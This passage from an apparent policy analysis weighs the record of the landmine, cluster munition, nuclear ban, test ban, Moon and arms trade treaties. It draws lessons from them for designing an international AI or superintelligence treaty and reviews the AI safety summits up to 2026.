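Axworthy's deadline would be easy to copy, but it was credible because a government offered to host the signing and a draft treaty followed within weeks. The Red Lines campaign's deadline came from non-profits and had neither. A country such as Norway or Canada could provide both. It would not need many allies to start, since the Oslo process began with 46 states and more than doubled that number in 15 months.

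MacKay's way of handling exceptions also looks useful. Suppose a draft rule prohibited AI systems from training their successors without human approval, and a developer wanted an exemption for small experimental models. The chair could ask the developer to show that such experiments had never produced a dangerous system, and ask critics to name a case in which one had. AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence, so they should attend as observers who could answer questions but not vote. Only about a dozen companies are at the frontier, so the organisers could invite each by name, and any that refused would have no one there to defend its claims.

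An AI version of the Red Cross study is possible for some rules but not others. Nobody could credibly conclude that frontier AI as a whole has only marginal value. But researchers could examine twenty past model launches and estimate how much revenue each company would have lost if outside testing had delayed the launch by eight weeks. If the loss were usually a small fraction of a year's revenue, developers would find it harder to call testing unaffordable. The study might instead find that delays are expensive, because eight weeks could be worth a great deal in a close race. The companies would also have detailed figures with which to dispute the findings, unlike the defence ministries of 1996.

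Self-selection weakens the comparison with the landmine treaty. Dozens of that treaty's members had mines to destroy or clear, but few members of an AI treaty would have a frontier developer to restrain. They could mainly control what happened on their own territory and what their own institutions bought, and in both areas they would face the problems that produced Article 21.

American companies run data centres in many other countries, much as the American military stored cluster munitions on British bases. The cluster munition treaty could work without settling whether a member state broke it by hosting foreign stockpiles. But an AI treaty would have to make clear whether a member state breaks it when an American company trains a prohibited model there, because foreign data centres might be the only part of frontier AI development its members could control.

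Members would also want to keep using American models in their hospitals, offices and armies, and the United States would probably press its allies for a clause allowing this. A similar clause in the cluster munition treaty did limited damage because the allies still gave up their own weapons, but in an AI treaty it could remove most of the treaty's effect. A narrower clause might let members keep any model they were already using when the treaty entered into force, but forbid them to buy a newer one from a developer that had broken the rule.

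## Measuring what the landmine and cluster munition bans changed

The landmine ban has been in force since 1999 and the cluster munition ban since 2010, long enough to judge both by what states have done. The results were fairly good for the first two decades. Then Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave several governments a strong reason to want the weapons back.

### Membership, stockpiles and casualties

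Most of the figures come from the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor, annual reports by the campaign groups that demanded the bans. These groups have an interest in the treaties' success, but nobody else collects as much data, and their recent findings are unfavourable to the treaties. The table uses the 2026 editions where possible, as summarised in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Figures on mine stocks and producers come from Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The landmine casualties include people hurt by other unexploded ordnance.

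| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| States parties | 162 | 112 |
| Members that have destroyed their stocks | 94 (including some that later left) | 42 |
| Weapons destroyed | More than 55 million | 1.49 million, holding 179 million submunitions |
| Members that have finished clearing their land | 31 by late 2025 | 11 |
| People killed or injured in 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |
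| Outsiders that still produce, or have not ruled it out | 12 | 18 |
| Confirmed use by a member since 2022 | Ukraine | None |

More than four-fifths of the world's countries belong to the landmine treaty, but it covers a smaller share of the world's landmines. Russia never joined and probably holds about 26 million mines. China, India, Pakistan and the United States also stayed out, and they hold millions more. The cluster munition treaty has a bigger gap, because every country that still makes cluster munitions is outside it.

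Clearing land is slow under both treaties. Croatia declared itself free of mines only in February 2026, three decades after its war. Members of the cluster munition treaty released 114 square kilometres of suspect land in 2025, 15 percent more than the year before, but only Bosnia has finished clearance in the past five years.

Casualty figures are a poor guide to how treaty members behave. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured more than 9,000 people in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, but the number has since almost doubled. Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the mine ban. Many of the mines are also home-made. In 2024, improvised mines hurt 2,077 people and factory-made anti-personnel mines 1,540, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025). Cluster munition casualties more than tripled in 2025, and 87 percent of them were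 in Ukraine, where neither side has joined the cluster munition ban.

### Whether members would have given the weapons up anyway

No member of the cluster munition treaty is known to have used, made or transferred the weapons since joining. The one possible exception is Mali, where somebody used them in May 2026. Mine Action Review, a group that monitors clearance, thinks they may have come from Africa Corps, a Russian force that supports the Malian army. If so, Mali would be responsible for the breach.

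The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against taking such records at face value in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. They defined an agreement's "depth" as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements give members a reason to cheat and therefore need enforcement, and the two weapons treaties have very little of it.

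The stockpile figures partly support this argument. Only 42 of the 112 members of the cluster munition treaty had declared stocks to destroy, so joining required almost nothing of most of the others. Even the 42 might have scrapped some of their weapons without a treaty. Germany and Britain had owned more than half of the 179 million submunitions, but many of these were old and unreliable. Britain withdrew its two oldest types in March 2007, more than a year before the treaty existed.

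The best way to separate a treaty's effect from differences in which states choose to join would be to compare members with non-members that had similar enemies and arsenals. Jana von Stein tried something similar in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), a statistical study of an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions. Much of the rule's apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for the kind of country that accepted it. Weapons bans offer too few cases for a similar calculation, but some individual countries are informative.

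Britain went to the 2008 talks hoping to keep two newer types of cluster munition and gave up both, so for those weapons the negotiations probably changed the outcome. Finland stayed out of the landmine treaty until 2012 because its army wanted mines for the eastern border. It then joined, destroyed about a million of them, and has now left so that it can have them again. A government has no reason to leave an agreement that only requires what it wants to do. The recent exits are therefore, oddly, some of the best evidence that the treaty had constrained anyone. (A sceptic could reply that these countries did not want mines in 2012 and do want them now, in which case the treaty was idle in between. Finland's long reluctance to join makes this less convincing in its case.)

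The border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025 is the nearest thing to an experiment, because both countries belong to the landmine treaty and neither belongs to the cluster munition treaty. According to Mines Action Canada, a Thai military spokesperson confirmed that Thailand had used cluster munitions. When mines injured Thai soldiers, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new ones. Cambodia denied it, and the latest Landmine Monitor could not confirm who was responsible. Thailand thus admitted using a weapon that neither country had renounced, while Cambodia's denial concerned a weapon that both had, but that denial does not prove that Cambodia laid no new mines.

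### What changed outside the treaties

Selection cannot explain changes in countries that never joined. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty can alter what governments consider acceptable even when the strongest states reject it. He compares the landmine treaty with the International Criminal Court and finds a clearer effect for landmines, since many countries that refused to join still moved closer to the treaty's rules.

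The United States is his most important case, and its policy has changed with almost every president. Bill Clinton refused to sign the treaty in 1997 but the next year set a goal of joining by 2006 if the Pentagon could find alternatives to its mines. George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004 but promised to stop using mines that stay live indefinitely. In 2014 Barack Obama ended production and then prohibited use outside the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump lifted these limits in January 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in June 2022. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to drop the Biden limits and write a new policy.

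American use of anti-personnel mines changed less than American policy on them. Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the end of 2024, the only known American use was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. But American forces spent most of those years fighting insurgents, against whom minefields are not much use, so they may have lost little by not using mines.

Some of the restraint also began too early for the treaty to have caused it. Congress suspended mine exports in 1992, the year the campaign for a ban began and five years before the treaty. Obama's decisions fit Bower's argument better. U.S. officials announced the end of production at a conference of the treaty's members in Mozambique, and said they were looking for a way to join the treaty eventually.

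The legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost disappeared. China, India, Israel, Russia and several other countries outside the mine ban treaty formally suspended exports, as the United States had already done. Stigma may be one reason, and another is that most of the countries that might have bought mines had promised not to.

The cluster munition treaty had a similar effect on at least one company. Textron, which made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon in the United States, stopped production in 2016 and told investors that the political climate made it hard to get export approval. The US government had recently suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which was dropping cluster bombs in Yemen.

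UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that only ten countries, none of them members of the treaty banning cluster munitions, used the weapons in the 15 years it covers. The campaign group Article 36 has "little doubt" that use would have been much more likely without the treaty (*Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs*). This is plausible, but a list of users cannot show how many other governments wanted the weapons and held back.

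The clearest sign of stigma is that states outside the treaty complain when an enemy uses cluster munitions. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) notes that Israel and Cambodia both did so in 2025. Yet according to a Mines Action Canada press release (2026), Israel agreed in September 2025 to manufacture cluster munitions for the United States, although it had announced in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped making them. Thailand voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty in 2021, but used the weapons in Cambodia four years later.

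### Transfers and exits since 2022

Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, and Ukraine has used both in return. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). Biden justified the transfers by saying that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. Ukraine promised in writing not to fire cluster munitions into cities and to record where it used them. The United States and Ukraine therefore still acted as if the weapon needed a justification.

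In November and December 2024 the United States also announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, apparently abandoning its 1992 moratorium. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russia now led its attacks with soldiers on foot and that Ukraine needed something to slow them.

American opposition has since become more open. In December 2025 the United States voted against the annual UN resolution on cluster munitions for the first time. Only Russia joined it, and the resolution passed with 138 votes. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, some of them Bulgarian. Bulgaria belongs to the treaty, which forbids its members to transfer the weapons or help anyone else do so.

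Five governments have left one or both treaties. Both treaties have the same exit rule, six months' notice and no departure during a war.

| Country | Treaty it left | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
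| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five countries gave Russia as the reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, announced its own plan two weeks later. None of the five was at war, so the withdrawals were lawful. At least 47 countries still condemned Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition treaty, according to Human Rights Watch.

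Ukraine had no such option. It announced on 29 June 2025 that it would leave the landmine treaty, and The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) cites military analysts who thought this could help slow the Russian advance. But under the rule about wars, a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension and applies in wartime too. Switzerland decided in October to object, as Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) notes. Mine Action Review called both the suspension and Ukraine's use of mines grave breaches, according to ReliefWeb's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). The critics seem to be legally right, but they are asking Ukraine to observe a limit that Russia never accepted while Russia is invading it.

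### The 2026 review conference in Laos

Members of the cluster munition treaty held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Laos has more unexploded submunitions than any other country, most of them from American bombing half a century ago. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) cites a Cambodian official as saying that the conference condemned any use of the weapons by anyone. Cambodia's delegation also condemned their use, although Cambodia has still not joined the treaty.

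The members also adopted an action plan for 2027 to 2032. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) praises the plan's stronger provisions on environmental risks. These provisions should help the people who clear land but will not affect whether armies use cluster munitions.

Funding may be the more immediate problem. The American aid freeze of February 2025 disrupted clearance in South-East Asia, and other large donors have begun to cut back, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). In Laos the cuts closed the main long-term project for survivors. The United States never joined either treaty, but its money had helped members meet their treaty commitments.

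### Did the norm depend on peace?

A pessimistic reading is that the bans lasted as long as their members felt safe. All six NATO members that have a land border with Russia belonged to the landmine treaty at the start of 2025, but only Norway was still a member at the end of February 2026. Of the six, only Norway and Lithuania had ever joined the cluster munition treaty, and Lithuania has withdrawn.

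The case for optimism is that more than 95 percent of the landmine treaty's members stayed. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined while five other states were leaving, and Vanuatu joined the cluster munition treaty six months after Lithuania left. No member outside Russia's neighbourhood has followed them out.

The number of remaining members is weaker evidence for the optimist's case than it looks, because most of them do not expect an invasion. Their decision to join was poor evidence for the same reason. Norway's decision to stay matters more because it borders Russia. Its government argued that if countries like Norway weakened their commitment, armed groups elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again. But the border is only about 200 kilometres long, and as a sponsor of both treaties, Norway had an unusual amount of reputation to lose.

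The evidence fits the pessimist's reading better for countries that fear invasion and the optimist's better for everyone else. Stigma seems to modestly discourage governments from using a weapon. That is enough to change a government's decision when it places little value on the weapon, and Finland's case suggests it can sometimes be enough even for a weapon the government values, if tensions are low. It has not been enough for most of the members that think they may soon have to fight Russia.

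The treaties' physical effects will outlast some states' commitments to them. Finland and Poland can lay mines again, but they first have to make or buy them because they destroyed their stockpiles.

### What this implies for AI

The 1996 Red Cross study found that mines had never played a major role in deciding a war, yet five governments gave up the ban when they felt threatened. Many governments expect AI to matter far more than mines, and the United States and China are already competing over it. A coalition should therefore not rely on stigma to stop either country from training stronger models. Stigma is more likely to work against uses that both could do without, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

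An AI treaty's rules on leaving would also need more care. Six months is not long to rebuild a stock of mines, but an AI developer could train a much better model in that time. A treaty could require 18 months' notice and keep the departing country's data centres open to inspectors throughout. Ukraine's experience suggests that even a strict exit clause will fail if a member believes obeying it means defeat. It may be better to let a member suspend one named obligation for six months if it can show the others that a rival has broken the same rule. Governments would sometimes abuse this, but other members would know which rule had lapsed and when it was due to return.

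An AI coalition could also prepare for the selection argument by collecting evidence before anyone signs. It could record how many weeks of outside testing each frontier developer allowed before its last ten launches, both in countries likely to join and in countries likely to stay out. If the average in the first group rose from two weeks to six after the treaty took effect, while the second group stayed at two, that would be good evidence that the treaty caused the increase. If the first group had already averaged six weeks, its longer testing could not be credited to the treaty.

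## Recognising a treaty that does not bind the states that matter

Several great powers stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties, but dozens of the members had weapons to destroy. A coalition can also end up with a treaty whose members have nothing to give up. None of the 75 parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has any. Major powers also stayed out of treaties on the Moon, nuclear tests and the arms trade, but their absence did much more damage in some cases than in others.

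### How the nuclear ban came about

By 2013 many non-nuclear states had lost patience waiting for the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, as they had promised in the NPT. Some of them formed what NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* calls the Humanitarian Initiative, which tried to shift the argument from military strategy to what the weapons do to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference. At the first, in Oslo in March 2013, relief agencies told some 127 governments that probably no state or organisation could cope with the aftermath of a nuclear explosion. Attendance rose to 146 governments in Nayarit in February 2014 and 158 in Vienna that December. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted the first two meetings, but the United States and Britain attended the third.

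The sponsors then went to the UN General Assembly, which voted in December 2016 to start negotiations, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member that did, because its parliament had insisted. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the finished text, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

Each party to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Parties also may not threaten to use the weapons, allow another country to keep them on their territory or help anyone break these rules. Any 50 states could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it, and it entered into force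 on 22 January 2021.

American pressure against the nuclear ban treaty seems to have worked only on countries that wanted American military help. In October 2016 the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against negotiations, and most did. In 2017 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis reportedly warned Sweden that signing could harm military cooperation. Sweden, which had voted for the treaty, decided in 2019 not to sign. In October 2020, when the treaty was close to its fiftieth ratification, the United States wrote to countries that had joined, told them they had made "a strategic error" and asked them to withdraw. None did, and Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification within days.

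### The review conference of 2026

The treaty's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, but 26 states that have signed without ratifying and 46 observers attended.

Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration as rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts". The declaration also warns that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, and calls on the nuclear states to ensure human control. The ban treaty's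 parties reached agreement more easily than the NPT's members had in May, largely because no state that supports nuclear deterrence had a vote.

The treaty parties' most practical decision was to set up a UN-managed programme for people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. It will match affected communities with governments and charities that offer money. The programme has no money of its own because the parties put off creating a trust fund.

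Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France expanded its compensation law that same week. The timing fits her claim, but veterans and test survivors in both countries had campaigned for decades, so the governments may have acted for domestic reasons.

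### What the nuclear ban has changed

Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that supports the treaty, tracks its effects with Austrian government funding. Its *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) found that all 99 states that had signed or joined by the end of 2025 were obeying the treaty's prohibitions, but so were 53 states that had done neither. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and don't want any, so they give up almost nothing by joining.

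The nuclear-armed states had 9,272 warheads available for use in 2017, when the Assembly's members adopted the treaty, and 9,745 at the start of 2026. The treaty probably did not cause this increase, which had more to do with worsening relations between the powers, but it did not prevent it. Another 33 countries, nearly all in Europe, rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence, and none of them has joined. A few sent observers to the treaty's first two meetings, but none of the 31 that vote against the treaty at the UN attended the third, in March 2025.

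The best evidence that the treaty has had an effect outside its member states comes from finance. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX found 260 banks, pension funds and other institutions with significant investments in 24 companies that make nuclear weapons, down from 287 a year earlier, according to a count cited by Norwegian People's Aid. The number has fallen every year since the treaty entered into force. In January 2018, six months after the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, announced that it would sell its holdings in such companies.

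In these figures, a small regional bank counts for as much as the world's largest asset manager, and other investors can buy whatever shares ABP sells. No company is known to have stopped making nuclear weapons for lack of finance. The trend may also reverse, because in December 2025 the European Commission approved rules that let funds classify investments in defence companies, including makers of nuclear weapons, as meeting environmental and social standards.

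Kazakhstan belongs to the treaty but leases Russia a missile range at Sary-Shagan. When a Russian intercontinental missile landed there in a test in April 2024, Norwegian People's Aid concluded that Kazakhstan had broken its promise not to assist activities the treaty prohibits. Russia appears not to have used the range for such a test in 2025, and it has been building another on its own territory. Russia may simply want a range it controls, but if Kazakhstan's membership influenced these changes, the treaty has slightly inconvenienced a nuclear power.

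In a survey of Japanese adults published in 2020, Baron, Gibbons and Herzog found that about 75 percent wanted Japan to join the treaty. None of the counter-arguments they tested turned the majority against it. Japan's government still votes against the treaty at the UN, so popular support has not been enough to change the policy of a country that relies on American protection.

### Whether the nuclear ban is empty, divisive or slow

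On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join. They argued that the treaty ignored the security reasons for deterrence, would not eliminate a single weapon and would create more division. Critics also say its verification provisions are weak. The treaty leaves members to designate later the body that would check a nuclear state's disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*.

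The criticisms that the treaty is empty and that it is divisive are somewhat at odds, since there would be little reason to write to every country that joined a treaty with no effect. In a 2016 paper, the United States had warned its allies that a ban could have wide-ranging effects. Its main concern was that a ban could make it politically harder for allied countries to host American weapons or train to use them. Five NATO members still host American nuclear bombs, and several European governments have become more interested in nuclear protection since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

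Supporters reply that stigma takes decades to build. Norwegian People's Aid notes that the nuclear ban treaty has gained members at roughly the same rate as the NPT and the 1972 ban on biological weapons did at the same age. This comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to both earlier treaties from the day they took effect, while no nuclear-armed state has yet joined the nuclear ban.

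We think the treaty has done little harm and some good, chiefly for test survivors, but has had almost no effect on nuclear arsenals. Its supporters' claim that it will matter eventually is hard to refute, but would be more convincing if they said what should have happened by, say, 2035, such as one host country returning its American bombs.

### The Moon Agreement

The 1979 Moon Agreement shows that the great powers can accept a treaty's text and still ignore the treaty. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union objected. The agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to set up an international system to govern mining there once mining is about to become feasible.

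The L5 Society, an American group that promoted space settlement, lobbied senators against the Moon Agreement, and the United States never signed it. The Soviet Union and China also stayed out, while India and France signed but did not ratify. The agreement entered into force in 1984 after only five ratifications and has 17 parties, none of which can send people into space on its own. Kazakhstan comes closest because it hosts crewed launches at Baikonur, but the rockets are Russian.

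The spacefaring countries then wrote different rules. A 2015 American law gives American citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 President Trump ordered the State Department to object to any claim that the Moon Agreement reflected customary law, which can bind states that never joined a treaty. That October the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, which say that extracting resources is not inherently a claim to territory. More than 55 countries have signed the accords.

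At least nine signatories of the Artemis Accords also belong to the Moon Agreement, including Australia, the Netherlands and Mexico. They can argue that the two texts are compatible. Saudi Arabia signed the accords in July 2022 and six months later became the first party to give notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement.

Because the space powers stayed outside the agreement, they could establish the opposite practice and attract the agreement's own members to it. The agreement also made this easier by postponing its mining rules until mining was almost possible. By then companies had plans and investors, and their governments had a reason to protect those companies.

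### A test ban that mostly works without being in force

Nuclear testing is the opposite case, because conduct changed although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, never took effect. India blocked the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996. Bill Clinton signed it two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

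The 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect all had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated. Britain, Russia and China insisted on including India, which had already said it would not sign, so the drafters gave a declared opponent a veto. Nine of the 44 have no ratification in effect. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country ratified recently, but ratifications from outside these nine bring the treaty no closer to taking effect.

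Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the half-century before 1996 and about ten in the thirty years since. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since the treaty opened for signature, and the last test was in September 2017.

The treaty is only partly responsible for the halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The United States had also carried out more tests than all other countries combined, and it later used computer simulations and laboratory experiments to maintain its warheads, so a halt protected its lead. But France and China tested until 1996 and stopped as the negotiations were ending, which suggests that the treaty at least affected the timing. States outside the treaty also faced sanctions for testing. The United States imposed them on India and Pakistan in 1998, though it lifted most of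 them within a few years, and the UN Security Council imposed them on North Korea from 2006.

The treaty's members cannot demand an inspection on the ground until the missing ratifications are made and the treaty is in force. Its monitoring network already operates and can detect explosions by seismic and other means, but the current dispute concerns alleged explosions so small that distant instruments might miss them.

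Russia could also step back more easily because the treaty was not in force. Had it been in force, a party would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events justified leaving. Russia instead passed a law in November 2023 revoking its ratification, saying that it wanted to match the American position. It remains a signatory (Herre, Rosado and Roser, 2024, *Status of countries regarding the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*).

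The United States then put the halt in testing in doubt. On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). On 5 November Putin told officials to draw up proposals for a possible Russian test. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020.

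None of these statements had led to a known nuclear explosion by September 2026. That month, *30 years later* (2026), a blog post from IPPNW, the international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, judged that every signatory was still complying. The halt in testing has thus survived a year of threats, but it has not yet had to hold against a government convinced it needed to test.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

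A party to the Arms Trade Treaty may not approve an export of conventional weapons if it knows they would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It must also assess other exports and refuse them if there is an overriding risk of serious abuse. The treaty took effect in December 2014, after 50 ratifications.

More than 115 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty, including major arms exporters such as France, Germany, Italy and Britain. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed. The United States signed in 2013, but the Trump administration told the UN in 2019 that it would not ratify the treaty and had no obligations from its signature. The United States and Russia together supplied about half of the world's major arms exports from 2020 to 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

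Their absence weakens the rules for members too, because modern weapons have parts from many countries. Several parties make components for the American F-35 fighter, which Israel has used in Gaza. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 licences for arms exports to Israel but exempted F-35 parts that go into a shared international pool, since withdrawing them could have disrupted the whole programme. The High Court in London rejected a challenge to the exemption in June 2025. A Dutch appeal court had gone further in February 2024 by ordering the government to stop exports of F-35 parts to Israel, although parts could still go to the United States. (The Dutch Supreme Court later told the government to reassess the licence itself.)

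The treaty's other effects are hard to judge. EU members had been bound by similar export rules since 2008, and after joining, Britain and France sold weapons to Saudi Arabia throughout its war in Yemen. The treaty relies on members' own reports, which some file late, keep confidential or don't file at all. Its main achievement may be giving courts and campaigners a standard to cite against governments that joined.

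### Four warning signs

These cases suggest four signs that a planner can check for while a treaty is still a draft. The table applies them to the four treaties. The assessments are rough, and four cases are too few to show how much each sign matters.

| | Nuclear ban | Moon Agreement | Test ban | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does any party have the thing the treaty restricts? | No | No | Yes, Britain and France have ratified | Yes, several large exporters |
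| Can holdouts stop it from entering into force? | No | No | Yes, nine still do | No |
| Do outsiders pay a price? | Slight, from some investors | None | Sometimes, through sanctions | Slight |
| Does anyone monitor the conduct? | Researchers count warheads, but the treaty has no inspectors | No | Yes, a worldwide network | Members report on themselves |
| What happened? | Usable warheads rose by 5 percent | Later laws permitted what it tried to control | Testing almost stopped | Unclear |

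The first sign, that a treaty's members have nothing to give up, seems to be the most serious. Such a treaty can't directly reduce anything, and its meetings lack the people who understand the technology best. The two treaties with this defect have had the weakest results. Both entered into force without difficulty, so taking effect quickly is not strong evidence that a treaty will work.

The test ban suggests that blocked entry into force does less damage than lawyers might expect if the important states have signed and have their own reasons to comply. But the treaty still lacks its strongest powers when a dispute begins. A waiver clause like the one in the 1967 Latin American treaty would have avoided this.

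Penalties and monitoring depend on each other. Governments could punish North Korea for testing because instruments had recorded the explosions. Even a coalition willing to impose penalties could not do so without a way to identify offenders.

### A superintelligence ban with 100 members

Suppose 100 states sign a treaty in 2028 promising never to develop superintelligence. None of them has a frontier developer. The treaty will enter into force once the 15 countries with the most AI computing power have ratified it. Members will meet every two years, and each will send the UN a one-page declaration that it has complied.

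All 100 members could truthfully sign that declaration on the first day, but so could the United States and China, because superintelligence does not yet exist. The planner should therefore check whether any member could carry out the last few steps towards superintelligence. Little of the world's AI computing power is outside the two great powers, and much of that would be in countries that had not signed. If the members hosted 6 percent of the total, mostly in data centres owned by American companies, they could not build a frontier model themselves, but they might still matter as places where others could train one.

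The rule on entry into force would be worse than the test ban's. The United States and China would both be among the 15 states that must ratify the treaty, so either could indefinitely prevent it from taking effect. Since neither would have signed, they would not have even a signatory's weak duty to respect the treaty's purpose.

The treaty would impose no noticeable cost on a developer in California. The developer could keep selling subscriptions in all 100 countries, and their public pension funds could keep buying its shares. No one would be monitoring its work, which is harder to observe from outside than a nuclear arsenal. The treaty would show all four warning signs, but its supporters could still announce that a majority of the world's governments had banned superintelligence.

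A better draft could remove one sign and weaken two others. It could enter into force after any 40 ratifications. It could forbid members to host training runs above a stated size unless inspectors had approved them, and set up an office of perhaps 30 people to visit the largest data centres each year. It could also require public pension funds to sell their shares in any company that refused to disclose its largest training runs. These measures would deny developers some places to train models and might embarrass a few of them, but the treaty would still not cover about 94 percent of the computing power.

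The coalition would also have less time than the nuclear ban's supporters have. Those supporters can wait for stigma to reduce arsenals that have existed for eighty years, because any reduction would still be useful decades from now. A ban on superintelligence has to work before anyone builds it. The Moon Agreement's sponsors also tried to act before the technology was ready, but they left the detailed rules for later, and companies arrived before those rules were written.

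Drafting cannot fix the absence of a member with a capable AI developer. The coalition could therefore delay the signing until at least one such country agrees to join. Adding France or South Korea would not bring in the most advanced developers, but either country would have something to give up, and its engineers could explain which clauses a company could easily evade.

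## Writing voluntary and regional rules for AI

The treaties banning mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons bind their members, but most of the great powers have not joined. AI diplomacy since 2023 has mostly produced non-binding texts, which the United States and China have sometimes signed. Middle powers started nearly all of these efforts, and small powers such as Costa Rica helped with some. Only a few of the texts changed what companies or governments did.

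### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more summits followed. Britain insisted on inviting China despite reported objections from other governments and unease among British MPs. BFPG (2023), a British foreign policy think tank, considered this inclusiveness the summit's main success. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that Bletchley was unique in taking seriously the possibility that AI companies will succeed in building artificial general intelligence.

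| Summit | Who endorsed the main government text | What the text mostly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Studying the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Severe risks, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments, including China but not the United States or Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
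| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 governments, including the United States and China | Spreading the benefits of AI, with safety as one of seven themes |

The number of signatories grew as the texts moved away from dangerous capabilities. The United States refused to sign at the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain also refused, but complained that the text lacked practical detail and said too little about national security. A year later, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States was still able to sign that summit's declaration because the text required nothing of its signatories.

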